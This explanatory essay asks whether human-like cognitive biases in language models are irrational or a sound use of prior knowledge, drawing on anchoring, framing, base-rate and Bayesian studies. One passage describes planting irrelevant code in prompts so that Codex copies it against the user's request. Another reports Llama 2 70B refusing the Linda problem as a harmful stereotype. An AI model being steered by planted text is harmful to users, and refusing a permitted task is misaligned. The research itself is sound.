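# Are Human-like Biases in Language Models Irrational, or a Reasonable Use of Prior Knowledge?

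## What counts as a bias, a heuristic and a prior

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment. Psychologists have catalogued them in people since the early 1970s. For example, people's estimates drift towards numbers they have just heard, and people overrate how common a thing is when examples come easily to mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing, and since about 2022 researchers have reported many of the same errors in them. Some researchers call these errors irrational, while others reply that a sound reasoner with limited information would also rely on what it had already learned and on information in the question.

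The result of one experiment can support both views. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to estimate quantities after it had seen a number. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and any shift of the estimate towards it an anchoring effect. Bose measured the shift with an index that is 0 when the anchor makes no difference and 1 when the estimates given after a low and a high anchor differ by as much as the anchors themselves. People score about 0.49. The model's median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities, which it could not have learned about in training, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning that the model more or less repeated the anchor as its answer.

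Bose's earlier drafts described this behaviour as mechanical, but the published paper gives equal weight to a second reading. When a quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information about it, so adopting it as the estimate is arguably right. On this reading, the model is odd because it either relies on the anchor fully or ignores it, whereas people who know a little about a quantity rely on the anchor a little. Deciding between the two readings would require testing the model on quantities it knows about to different degrees, which Bose has not yet done.

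An anchoring effect is an anchoring bias only when the shift is larger than the anchor's value as evidence justifies. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models the same numbers described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. A random number justifies no shift, but the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, moved almost all the way towards it (about 0.95 on a similar index), while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved. Qwen3-8B's answers are therefore much harder to defend than those of gpt-oss-120B on invented commodities.

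### Heuristics and the errors that reveal them

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the classic statement of what psychologists call the heuristics-and-biases programme. A heuristic is a shortcut for reaching a judgment. Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works fairly well because distant objects look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor.

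Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people use three heuristics to judge probabilities and quantities. With representativeness, people judge, for example, how likely a man is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles the stereotype of one. With availability, they judge how common something is by how readily instances come to mind, which covers both what they recall and how easy recalling it feels. With anchoring-and-adjustment, they start from a given value and adjust it, usually too little.

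We can't observe a heuristic directly. A correct judgment is poor evidence of how someone reached it, because many procedures would give the same answer, so errors are more informative. For example, most people judge that more English words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter, though the opposite is true. Words are much easier to recall by their first letter, so someone who relies on whatever words come to mind will make this mistake, unlike someone who works from word counts.

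The evidence for anchoring had the same form. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested this question and several variants on six open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, all very small and old by current standards. Most of the shifts were in the same direction as in humans, though their size varied a great deal.

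Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", and they studied the errors to find out how judgment works. But in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) acknowledged that "the method has become a significant part of the message". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, describes the result as a divorce, in which researchers began to study biases in their own right, whether or not they could name the heuristic behind them.

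Most work on language models belongs to this later stage. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on six biases, and counted any sensitivity to a prompt feature that shouldn't matter as a bias. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in every model, although with five test items per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Kraishan's measure still counts a reversed effect as a bias, but such an effect gives no reason to think the model uses the human shortcut.

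### Departure from which standard?

Once biases no longer stand for heuristics, they need their own definition, and Thorstad takes one from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Kelly's book *Bias* (2023) defines a bias as involving "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". Random errors do not count, and neither does failure to meet a standard that nobody ought to meet. Anyone who shows bias in this critical sense has judged badly.

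Statisticians use "bias" neutrally. They call an estimation procedure biased if its average result differs from the true value, and a biased procedure can be better than an unbiased one. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate how often it lands heads. The unbiased estimate is the share of heads in the ten tosses. A cautious person might instead report the point halfway between that share and 50%, because most coins are nearly fair. If the coin's true rate is 60%, the cautious estimate is biased towards 50%, but its average squared error is about 0.009, against 0.024 for the unbiased one. If the true rate is 90%, the cautious estimate does far worse (0.042 against 0.009). Relying on a prior expectation produces statistical bias in both cases, and whether it helps depends on how well the expectation fits the coin.

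Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that Kelly's theory should not posit a non-pejorative sense of "bias". For language models, the choice of norm matters more than that question. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth had fitted their beliefs to the evidence they had. They were systematically wrong, but the reviewer denies that they were biased. Kelly treats accuracy as a norm in its own right and so has to disagree.

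Anyone who scores a model faces the same choice. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive bias in language models as systematic, reproducible deviation from computable correct answers. If the correct answer is a fact about the world, this definition requires the model to be accurate, however misleading its information was. If the correct answer is the probability supported by the stated evidence, the definition is much closer to the reviewer's norm.

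It is also unclear whether a language model can violate norms at all, since it may lack understanding or agency. Thorstad avoids this question with a surrogate account, on which a model shows a cognitive bias if the same behaviour would be a cognitive bias in a person. Someone who thinks that quite different norms apply to models will reject this account, but they also have little reason to look for human biases in models.

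### Bayes' rule

The standard for weighing old knowledge against new evidence is Bayes' rule. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a possibility before considering the evidence at hand. The posterior is the probability after the reasoner has taken the evidence into account by the rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The arithmetic is easier with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

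Suppose 10% of a factory's machines have a fault, and a warning light is four times as likely to come on in a faulty machine as in a sound one. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 9. When the light comes on, the odds are multiplied by four to give 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting machines gives the same result. If the light comes on in 80 of 100 faulty machines and in 180 of 900 sound ones, then 80 of the 260 machines with lit warnings are faulty. The warning roughly triples the probability of a fault, but the machine is still more likely to be sound.

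The 10% in this example is a base rate, meaning how common a category is in the relevant population, and people tend to give base rates too little weight. Tversky and Kahneman showed participants short personality sketches, telling some that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. However strongly a sketch suggests an engineer, it multiplies the odds of "engineer" by the same factor in both groups, so those odds should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher in the first group than in the second. Participants gave nearly the same probabilities in both. They used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but when given a sketch written to contain no useful information, they answered 50% for either group. In a later summary, Kahneman and Tversky made the milder claim that people underweight stated base rates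 but do not ignore them.

Bayes' rule determines how to get from a prior to a posterior, but it does not supply a sensible prior. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a gambler who thinks tails is more likely after every run of heads. The gambler's probabilities can be perfectly coherent, meaning that they are consistent with one another under the laws of probability, and still conflict with the ordinary belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. So anyone who defends a judgment as a reasonable use of prior knowledge has to show that the prior was reasonable to rely on, as well as that the calculation was correct.

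### Where a language model has priors and where it meets evidence

To speak of a language model's priors is to interpret its behaviour, since the model stores no list of hypotheses and their probabilities. Pretraining gives this interpretation a fairly clear basis. Developers adjust the model until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of documents, so continuations that were common there tend to receive high probability later, other things being equal. Huang and colleagues suggest that because people wrote most of the documents, a model may pick up human shortcuts along with human language.

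Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change these tendencies. Kraishan cites one study in which training models to follow instructions introduced biases that the original models lacked, and another in which errors familiar from earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the influence of anchors through the internal connections of Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The connections that mattered most before fine-tuning were a less reliable guide to anchoring in the fine-tuned model.

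A model receives new evidence through its prompt. Valencia-Clavijo measured the effect of this evidence without relying on the model's stated opinion. He computed the probability that each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, scaled the 101 probabilities to sum to one, and compared the distributions under a low and a high anchor. With no anchor in the prompt, such a distribution is about the closest we can get to a model's prior for that question.

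A prompt supplies evidence, but its wording also affects which parts of a model's training influence the answer. Bose placed gpt-oss-120B among scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. The model never agreed with them unless the prompt named the famous conformity experiment on which the task was based, in which case it agreed in 83% of trials. The name gave no information about the lines. It may have led the model to draw on training text about how people behave in that experiment, or the model may have taken it as a hint about what to do.

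### The older dispute about people

Psychologists argued over human rationality for decades before anyone tested a language model. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, accused Tversky and Kahneman of taking a rule from a statistics textbook and treating every departure from it as an error. His main example was the Linda problem, in which people read a short description of a woman who sounds like a feminist. When asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. That breaks the conjunction rule, because feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers.

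Gigerenzer replied that "probable" has other legitimate meanings in English, such as "plausible", and that many people take the option "bank teller" to imply that Linda is not a feminist. He also noted that some statisticians refuse to apply probability to single events. When experimenters asked about frequencies instead, the share of people who broke the rule fell from about 85% to 20% or less. He also thought the heuristics were too vague to explain anything, since a researcher can cite representativeness when people neglect base rates and anchoring when they give base rates too much weight.

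Kahneman and Tversky answered that most of their evidence did not depend on contested ideas about probability. For example, the African share of the United Nations' membership is a matter of record, and a number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on it. They also argued that frequencies do not always help people judge correctly. In one experiment that they cite, participants diagnosed patients over 250 trials with immediate feedback. They then estimated how often each symptom went with each of two diseases as if the diseases were equally common, although one had appeared three times as often as the other. The reply is strong for anchoring and base rates, but weaker for the Linda problem, where the dispute is over what the question means.

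Another defence of shortcuts is the resource-rational view. Its supporters, including the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, accept that shortcuts cause errors but hold that a mind with limited time and computing power should use the procedure that best balances accuracy and effort. If each further minute of thought improves an estimate less than the minute before, at some point it is right to stop and accept the remaining error. This defence does not apply straightforwardly to language models. If their errors came from reasoning too briefly, more reasoning should reduce them, but Kraishan found no reliable decline in bias as models wrote longer reasoning, at least over the modest range the experiment covered.

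The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West thought such defences were too easy to make. They compared the defenders to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. A Panglossian always blames the norm or the task, never the person, when someone's behaviour departs from the norm. Stanovich and West also found that, on several of the disputed problems, people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the textbook answer, which counts against the view that this answer is misguided. A defender can still suggest that such people are better at working out what an experimenter wants.

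In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) rejects the comparison with Pangloss because a defender can contest some allegations of bias and accept others. He accepts one that involves a well-known problem about a disease threatening 600 people. Participants choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or deaths, although the outcomes are identical. Talboy and Fuller (2023) found the same pattern in language models, and Thorstad regards it as real and undesirable.

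## The case that the errors are irrational

Errors on the disease problem are hard to excuse because we can recognise them without knowing which answer is right. If 600 people are at risk and a programme saves 200 of them, then 400 die. Someone might sensibly prefer either that programme or a gamble, but the choice shouldn't depend on whether the description mentions the survivors or the dead.

The same argument applies to judgments of fact, where it makes the strongest case that the errors are irrational. Irrelevant information is equally likely whether a hypothesis is true or false, so under Bayes' rule it leaves the odds unchanged, whatever the prior. If adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt changes a model's answer, no prior about the answer can explain the change.

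A defender can still dispute that the sentence was irrelevant. Even when a number comes from a wheel of fortune, a reasoner can safely ignore it only if they know where it came from. So critics need cases where the model had enough information to tell that a feature was irrelevant.

### Choices that change with the wording

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. Most people take the certain option in the first group and the gamble in the second. This is known as a framing effect. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave both wordings to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and to GPT-4 that August. All three changed their choice with the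 wording and gave long explanations for their choices. When Talboy and Fuller retested Bard in August, it chose consistently.

The test was small, with one answer to each wording per session. Talboy and Fuller also told the chatbots to imagine being human and said that guesses were acceptable, so a model that followed the instruction well would have answered as a typical person does. In the earlier version of his paper, Thorstad nevertheless accepted the framing effect as a genuine bias. In the later version, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he lists framing effects among the allegations that still need careful assessment.

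It is hard to write two descriptions that are exactly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better than the version with 400 deaths. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) describe two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. They count choosing the second as a bias, reasoning that the first succeeds 89% of the time. But an operation can fail without killing the patient, so the second surgeon may have the lower mortality rate.

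*CBEval* (2024) describes another reversal, in which a model strongly favoured a stock when the prompt described it positively and turned against it when the prompt described it negatively. *CBEval* also looks for the point at which a model correctly infers that a lower percentage of losses means a higher percentage of gains. A model that fails to infer this has misread the figures, which is a different error from basing the choice on the tone of the description.

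A pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky is a clearer example of irrationality. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both times the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

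### Why beliefs and preferences diverge

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions, including these gambles, 100 times each. They put both halves of the pair in the same prompt, so a model that switched would contradict itself within one response. Six questions concerned preferences, such as choosing between gambles, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability. They called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory (the standard theory of choice under risk) and Bayes' rule, and human-like if it departed from these in the way most people do.

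The largest models in the test gave mostly human-like answers to many of the preference questions and mostly rational answers to the belief questions:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models from the same developers showed both tendencies less strongly. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the belief questions rationally. All these models are now several generations old, so the trend may not have continued.

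Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about the divergence. Larger models learn from more data with more computing power, which should help them answer statistical questions correctly. Developers also train models on human feedback, and rewarding responses that people like may teach models to choose as people do. The comparison can't confirm either conjecture, because newer models differ from older ones in their data, design and fine-tuning all at once. A better test would compare the same model before and after feedback training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, cite such a study by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning could strengthen two biases in choice. It could also strengthen the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions, so its effects are not limited to preferences.

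The preference results are hard to defend as a use of prior knowledge. A model may have correctly learned that most people switch between the two gambles, which would help it predict what people will do. But that knowledge gives it no reason to switch when asked what to choose.

Some of the switching may still be imitation. The share of rational answers to preference questions rose by 4.3 percentage points when Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors, and fell by 3.9 points when the models were told to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors. Both effects are small, and adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not raise the share further.

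Not all of the belief results were favourable. In another experiment, Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a fluctuating quantity and asked them to forecast it. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged fairly well how much of each value would carry over to the next, but they overestimated how much would remain five steps later, as people do. When the prompt also described the process that generated the numbers, the models' one-step forecasts got worse, although people's forecasts had not changed when they were given the same information. A reasoner who used accurate information properly would not expect it to make forecasts worse, so this is a better example of irrationality than many of the classic puzzles.

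### The irrelevant function

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, extended the idea of framing by adding irrelevant material to the prompt. They worked mainly with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code (not the company's later coding agent of the same name). The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, describes in English what it should do, and provides a few examples of correct results.

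Before each problem, Jones and Steinhardt inserted the opening of another, randomly chosen problem, followed by one line of code that did nothing useful. The line might print "Hello world!" or report that the function had not been written yet. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the insertion and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on the line. It copied the planted line word for word in 62% to 93% of its outputs, although the same lines appeared in at most 11.5% of its outputs without the insertion. Salesforce's CodeGen model behaved similarly. Chance can't explain the difference, because both models always chose the most probable next piece of text.

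Jones and Steinhardt ran a separate experiment with anchor functions, which contain part of a correct solution. Thorstad replies that models like Codex had learned from mostly helpful prompts, and so could reasonably treat whatever appeared in a prompt as relevant. This reply also has some force for the irrelevant function, because one unfinished function often follows another in real code files, and a program that predicts the rest of the file might reasonably predict a second one.

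But the prompt also described the function the user wanted and gave examples of what it should return. Those were much better evidence about the task than a line from some other function. One of the planted lines returned "False" even where the problem called for a different type of result, and Codex copied it in 65.6% of cases. A presumption of relevance can justify giving the planted line some weight, but not letting it override explicit instructions. The behaviour is therefore a mistake if the task was to write the requested function, though perhaps not if the task was only to predict text.

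Codex is now outdated, and current models solve nearly all of the HumanEval problems. The closest recent evidence is Jhang's experiment with random numbers, in which irrelevant material still largely determined a small model's answers but had little effect on those of much stronger models.

### How often models give the biased answer

To find out how common such errors are, Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and varied the details of each automatically. They collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models and counted how often each model gave the answer they had marked as biased. Averaged over the eight biases, this share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open-weight model.

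A model that chose between the two surgeons at random would give the biased answer half the time, so a share near 50% on questions like that one may reflect guessing. Knipper and colleagues also used a program to infer each answer from the options the response mentioned and the tone of the surrounding words, and this program could have misread some responses.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell as models grew, from 57.3% with 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% with 7 billion and 30.6% with 32 billion, but it was the same with 72 billion. The abstract states that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", whereas the conclusion describes a reduction of up to 39.5%. The figure equals the gap in percentage points between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Since OpenAI has not published the size of o4-mini, and the two models differ in many other ways, the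 Qwen2.5 results are a better guide to the effect of size.

Training a model to reason in writing before it answers seemed to reduce framing bias. Qwen2.5-14B gave the biased answer to 63.5% of the framing questions, while a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason this way did so on 17.4%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell only from 30.3% to 28.3% with such training. Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable improvement on the other biases.

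They also tested prompts at five levels of detail. The average share of biased answers fell from 39.0% with the least detailed prompts to 34.5% with the most detailed. On availability questions, such as whether to fly after hearing about a plane crash, it fell by up to 14.9 points. Overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation, got worse. The abstract reports an increase of up to 8.8%, but the averages for each level show a larger one, from 33.3% at the first level to 47.7% at the third.

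Defenders could argue that the general improvement supports their view, since a model with more information should rely less on its prior. However, the more detailed prompts also asked the models to be objective and accurate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of that instruction.

### From "human-like" to "irrational"

More fundamentally, some of the answers Knipper and colleagues count as biased are reasonable. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist. One is wearing overalls and the other dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues consider it biased to guess that the second is the therapist, because either person is equally likely to be. But the two are equally likely only before you see their clothes. Suppose that, of these two outfits, electricians wear overalls 60% of the time and therapists 5% of the time. The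 odds that the person in dress trousers is the therapist are then (0.60 × 0.95) to (0.05 × 0.40), or 28.5 to 1.

Talboy and Fuller make a similar mistake with Steve, a shy and helpful man whom all three chatbots judged most likely to be a librarian. They say the rational answer was that all five listed occupations were equally likely. But the description is evidence about Steve's occupation, and the occupations have different base rates. The chatbots may well have given the base rates too little weight, but comparing their answers with equal probabilities can't show that.

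Knipper and colleagues also count it as a bias to choose a certain 100 coins over a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but disliking risk is consistent with expected utility theory. Bini and colleagues, by contrast, treat risk aversion as rational, as long as it doesn't vary with how the choice is described.

For these reasons, a match with a human bias is not enough to show that a model is irrational. One must also argue, separately for each task, that people are wrong to answer as they do. This is easiest to argue when two descriptions are equivalent or the model has been told that a number is random, and hardest when the supposed bias is the use of a stereotype that contains some information.

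Models can also be irrational without resembling people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who define rationality as reasoning by the rules of logic and probability, gave seven models twelve tasks from psychology, ten times each. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4 did best, reaching the correct answer by sound reasoning in 69.2% of its responses. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, in 21.7% of its responses. All seven models made human-like errors less often than other errors.

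One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, a host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times out of three. Llama 2 7B wrote that the contestant would lose by keeping the first door and win by switching, but concluded that switching made no difference. People often get this problem wrong, but not by contradicting themselves in that way. In another task, Bard's reasoning identified the two letters that needed to be turned over, but its answer included only one of them. No prior belief about doors or letters would make either answer reasonable.

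Some failures had less to do with reasoning. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of cases, and it refused the Linda problem on the grounds that the question was a harmful stereotype. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) warns against overlooking factors like this, which can prevent a model from showing an ability it has, and against dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare interpreting models to the work of social scientists who meet strange behaviour in another culture. They argue that some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms than as a failure of reasoning. Codex's copying might be an example, if a tendency to repeat recent text explains it better than a mistaken judgment about what the user wanted.

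### Different answers to the same question

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the same model often answered a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. They call this an additional layer of irrationality. This inconsistency seems to fit the strongest form of the critics' argument, since neither the prompt nor the model's prior changed between runs.

The defenders' best reply is that the variation comes from how chatbots produce text. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left it at its default. The same probabilities can therefore produce ten different answers. It is also hard to compare models with people, because psychologists usually ask each participant a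 question only once. Bini and colleagues treat each run as a separate participant, and on that view disagreement between runs is no more irrational than disagreement between people.

This explains the variation but doesn't fully justify it. Suppose a model's evidence supports one answer with 70% probability and another with 30%. The model will be right 70% of the time if it always gives the first answer, but only 58% of the time if it chooses randomly in proportion to those probabilities (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Random choice is useful for writing varied prose, but it wastes information when a question has one correct answer.

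Developers could set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable text. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi object that this hides the problem, because a small change in the setting can change the results drastically. The objection is strongest for logic and arithmetic, where the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. If a model solves the Linda problem on some runs and fails on others, missing evidence can't explain the failures, and at best the model has the ability but uses it unreliably.

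Still, unreliability is different from bias, which on Kelly's definition has to be systematic. Repeated runs can separate the two. If a model's wrong answers to the disease problem varied at random, they would appear equally often under both wordings, whereas a framing effect would make the model choose one programme more often under one wording than the other. Talboy and Fuller's single answers can't separate them, because a model that chose at random would have switched programmes half of the time, and in the human direction a quarter of the time.

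## The case that the errors are reasonable uses of prior knowledge

On Kelly's definition, a consistent pattern of answers is a bias only if it departs from a genuine norm. Defenders of the models mostly dispute that such a norm exists, and Thorstad makes their fullest case in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He draws on vindicatory arguments, which philosophers and psychologists developed to show that an apparent bias in people is reasonable once we describe the task, the norm or the environment properly. He claims that many of them are at least as plausible for language models as for people.

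Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts arguments that vindicate biases in people must accept them for models too, or point to a difference that matters. If those arguments fail for people, Thorstad gives us little reason to excuse models.

### Holding models to the standard for people

Thorstad uses "bias" in a critical sense because those who accuse language models of bias do. Jones and Steinhardt, for example, define biases as "systematic patterns of deviation from rational judgment". The statisticians' neutral sense, in which a bias may be harmless or even useful, would have made his task easier. Gigerenzer also takes the accusation to involve norms, since he complains that they are too narrow. The accusers therefore have to show both that a model's answers violate a norm and that the norm is worth following.

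Thorstad's surrogate account applies the same standard to models as to people. Suppose a person reads a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous actors, and later misremembers it as containing more women. If the person's error is an availability bias, then so is the same error by a model under similar conditions, and anything that excuses the person's error also excuses the model's.

The person has to rely on memory, whereas a model usually has the list in its prompt while it answers. To make the conditions similar, the model should be compared with someone who can see the list, and that person would have little excuse for miscounting.

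The account covers a model's answers and, if models reason at all, their reasoning. Judging by human standards is riskier for reasoning than for answers, because, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* points out, a model may solve a problem competently by a method that people don't use. Thorstad sets aside the quality of the training data, so a model that draws sensible conclusions from unrepresentative text is not biased in his sense, even if its answers are badly wrong.

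### Four ways to answer an accusation

Thorstad answers accusations in four ways, all familiar from the debate about people:

- He clarifies the concept. "Availability" can mean how easy remembering feels or how much information someone has stored, and relying on stored information is often sensible.
- He challenges the norm. If one answer was much more common than the others in training, a model need not treat them all as equally likely when a question contains no useful information.
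- He recasts logical tasks as probabilistic ones. Someone asked to test an "if … then" rule may reasonably look for evidence that two things usually go together, instead of looking for a counterexample.
- He considers the environment in which people will use the system. A coding model that relies on the code in its prompt will do well if users rarely try to mislead it.

These arguments need different kinds of support. Clarifying a concept can show that an accusation is incomplete, but the model may still have misused the information. Recasting a task assumes that the model interpreted the question in a particular way, which experimenters can test by stating the question more explicitly. The argument from the environment depends on how people use the system. For example, relying on the prompt is more reasonable for a tool that completes its user's own code than for an assistant that reads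 web pages written by strangers.

Thorstad uses the four strategies against only three accusations, concerning availability, anchoring and a logic problem, though someone determined to defend the models could use them to excuse almost any error. He says that researchers still have to assess the other accusations, including neglect of base rates, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and recency bias (giving too much weight to whatever came last). In an earlier blog post, he linked many accusations to a "bias bias" among researchers. He also wrote that algorithms often do badly on a different kind of bias, unfairness towards marginalised groups, and that nobody should play this down.

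### The argument from convergence

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Thorstad yet, but several experiments bear on his most general argument. That argument starts from a finding by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), who gave logic problems to people and to models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now old, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. On the harder problems, both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when the content fitted what people ordinarily believe. Thorstad argues that it would be somewhat surprising if such different systems happened to make the same mistake, and less surprising if the demands of the task had led both to the same good solution.

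Bayes' rule shows how much this argument depends on language models being independent of people. Suppose a model would show a human pattern with 90% probability if the pattern were a good solution, and with 10% probability if it were a mistake. Finding the pattern in a model then multiplies the odds that the pattern is reasonable by nine. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up human mistakes from it. If that raises the 10% to 80%, the odds are multiplied by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Starting from even odds, the probability that the pattern is reasonable rises to 90% if the model is independent of people, but only to 53% if it learned from them.

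Lampinen and colleagues describe both possibilities without choosing between them. Models may have copied faulty inferences from the people who wrote their training text. Alternatively, relying on familiar content may help people draw accurate conclusions in everyday situations and help models predict text, most of which is believable. To find out which features of training produce the effect, they suggest changing how models are trained.

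### Do models copy human errors?

Models can copy people's choices from a prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024, about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. They added that people preferred one currency, choosing, for example, 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount in one currency and a lottery that always paid 10 units, but in a randomly selected currency. When the guaranteed amount was also 10 units, the models followed the reported preference in 37.5% of runs. When it was only 5 units, they still did so in 17% of runs, giving up half the money to get the popular currency.

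The models followed the reports about as strongly when the reports were uninformative as when they were informative. For example, a choice of 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas doesn't show that people like Tenits better, since 12 is more than 11. However, the prompt said that people "tend to treat them differently", so a cooperative reader might well infer a preference. This excuses the inference about what people like, but not the models' decision to give up money because of it.

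Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o gave losses about 9% more weight when it had no research to read. It gave them 79% more after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, even though the paper presented loss aversion as a bias. Qwen2.5-72B changed much less. Yechiam and Tarabeih had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could interpret as an instruction to answer as the people in the paper did. Even if GPT-4o copied the bias from the prompt, that makes it plausible that models copy biases from their training text but doesn't demonstrate it.

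In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where in training the biases arise by fine-tuning two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They measured 32 biases and found that the overall pattern depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. This doesn't settle whether models copy human errors, because pretraining data contains both human mistakes and information about the world.

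The same study gives a reason to doubt that models converge. In their original fine-tuned versions, T5 showed the human tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain, while OLMo showed the opposite tendency (0.17 and −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1). Itzhak and colleagues chose these two models partly because they differed, so such disagreements may not be common. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that only a minority of errors were human-like, and most of the biases that Kraishan tested in newer models leaned away from the human direction. The effect of believable content supports the convergence argument better than most biases do.

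### Shared causes that are not good reasons

A model trained on no human text could not have copied human reasoning. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny model on a million equations of the kind used to value gambles and delayed payments. In one version, numbers appeared as often as they do in real life, where small sums of money are much more common than large ones. The model's internal representations then showed distortions like those that economists have inferred from human choices. For example, the representations changed more steeply with losses than with gains. The distortions were weaker when all numbers were equally common.

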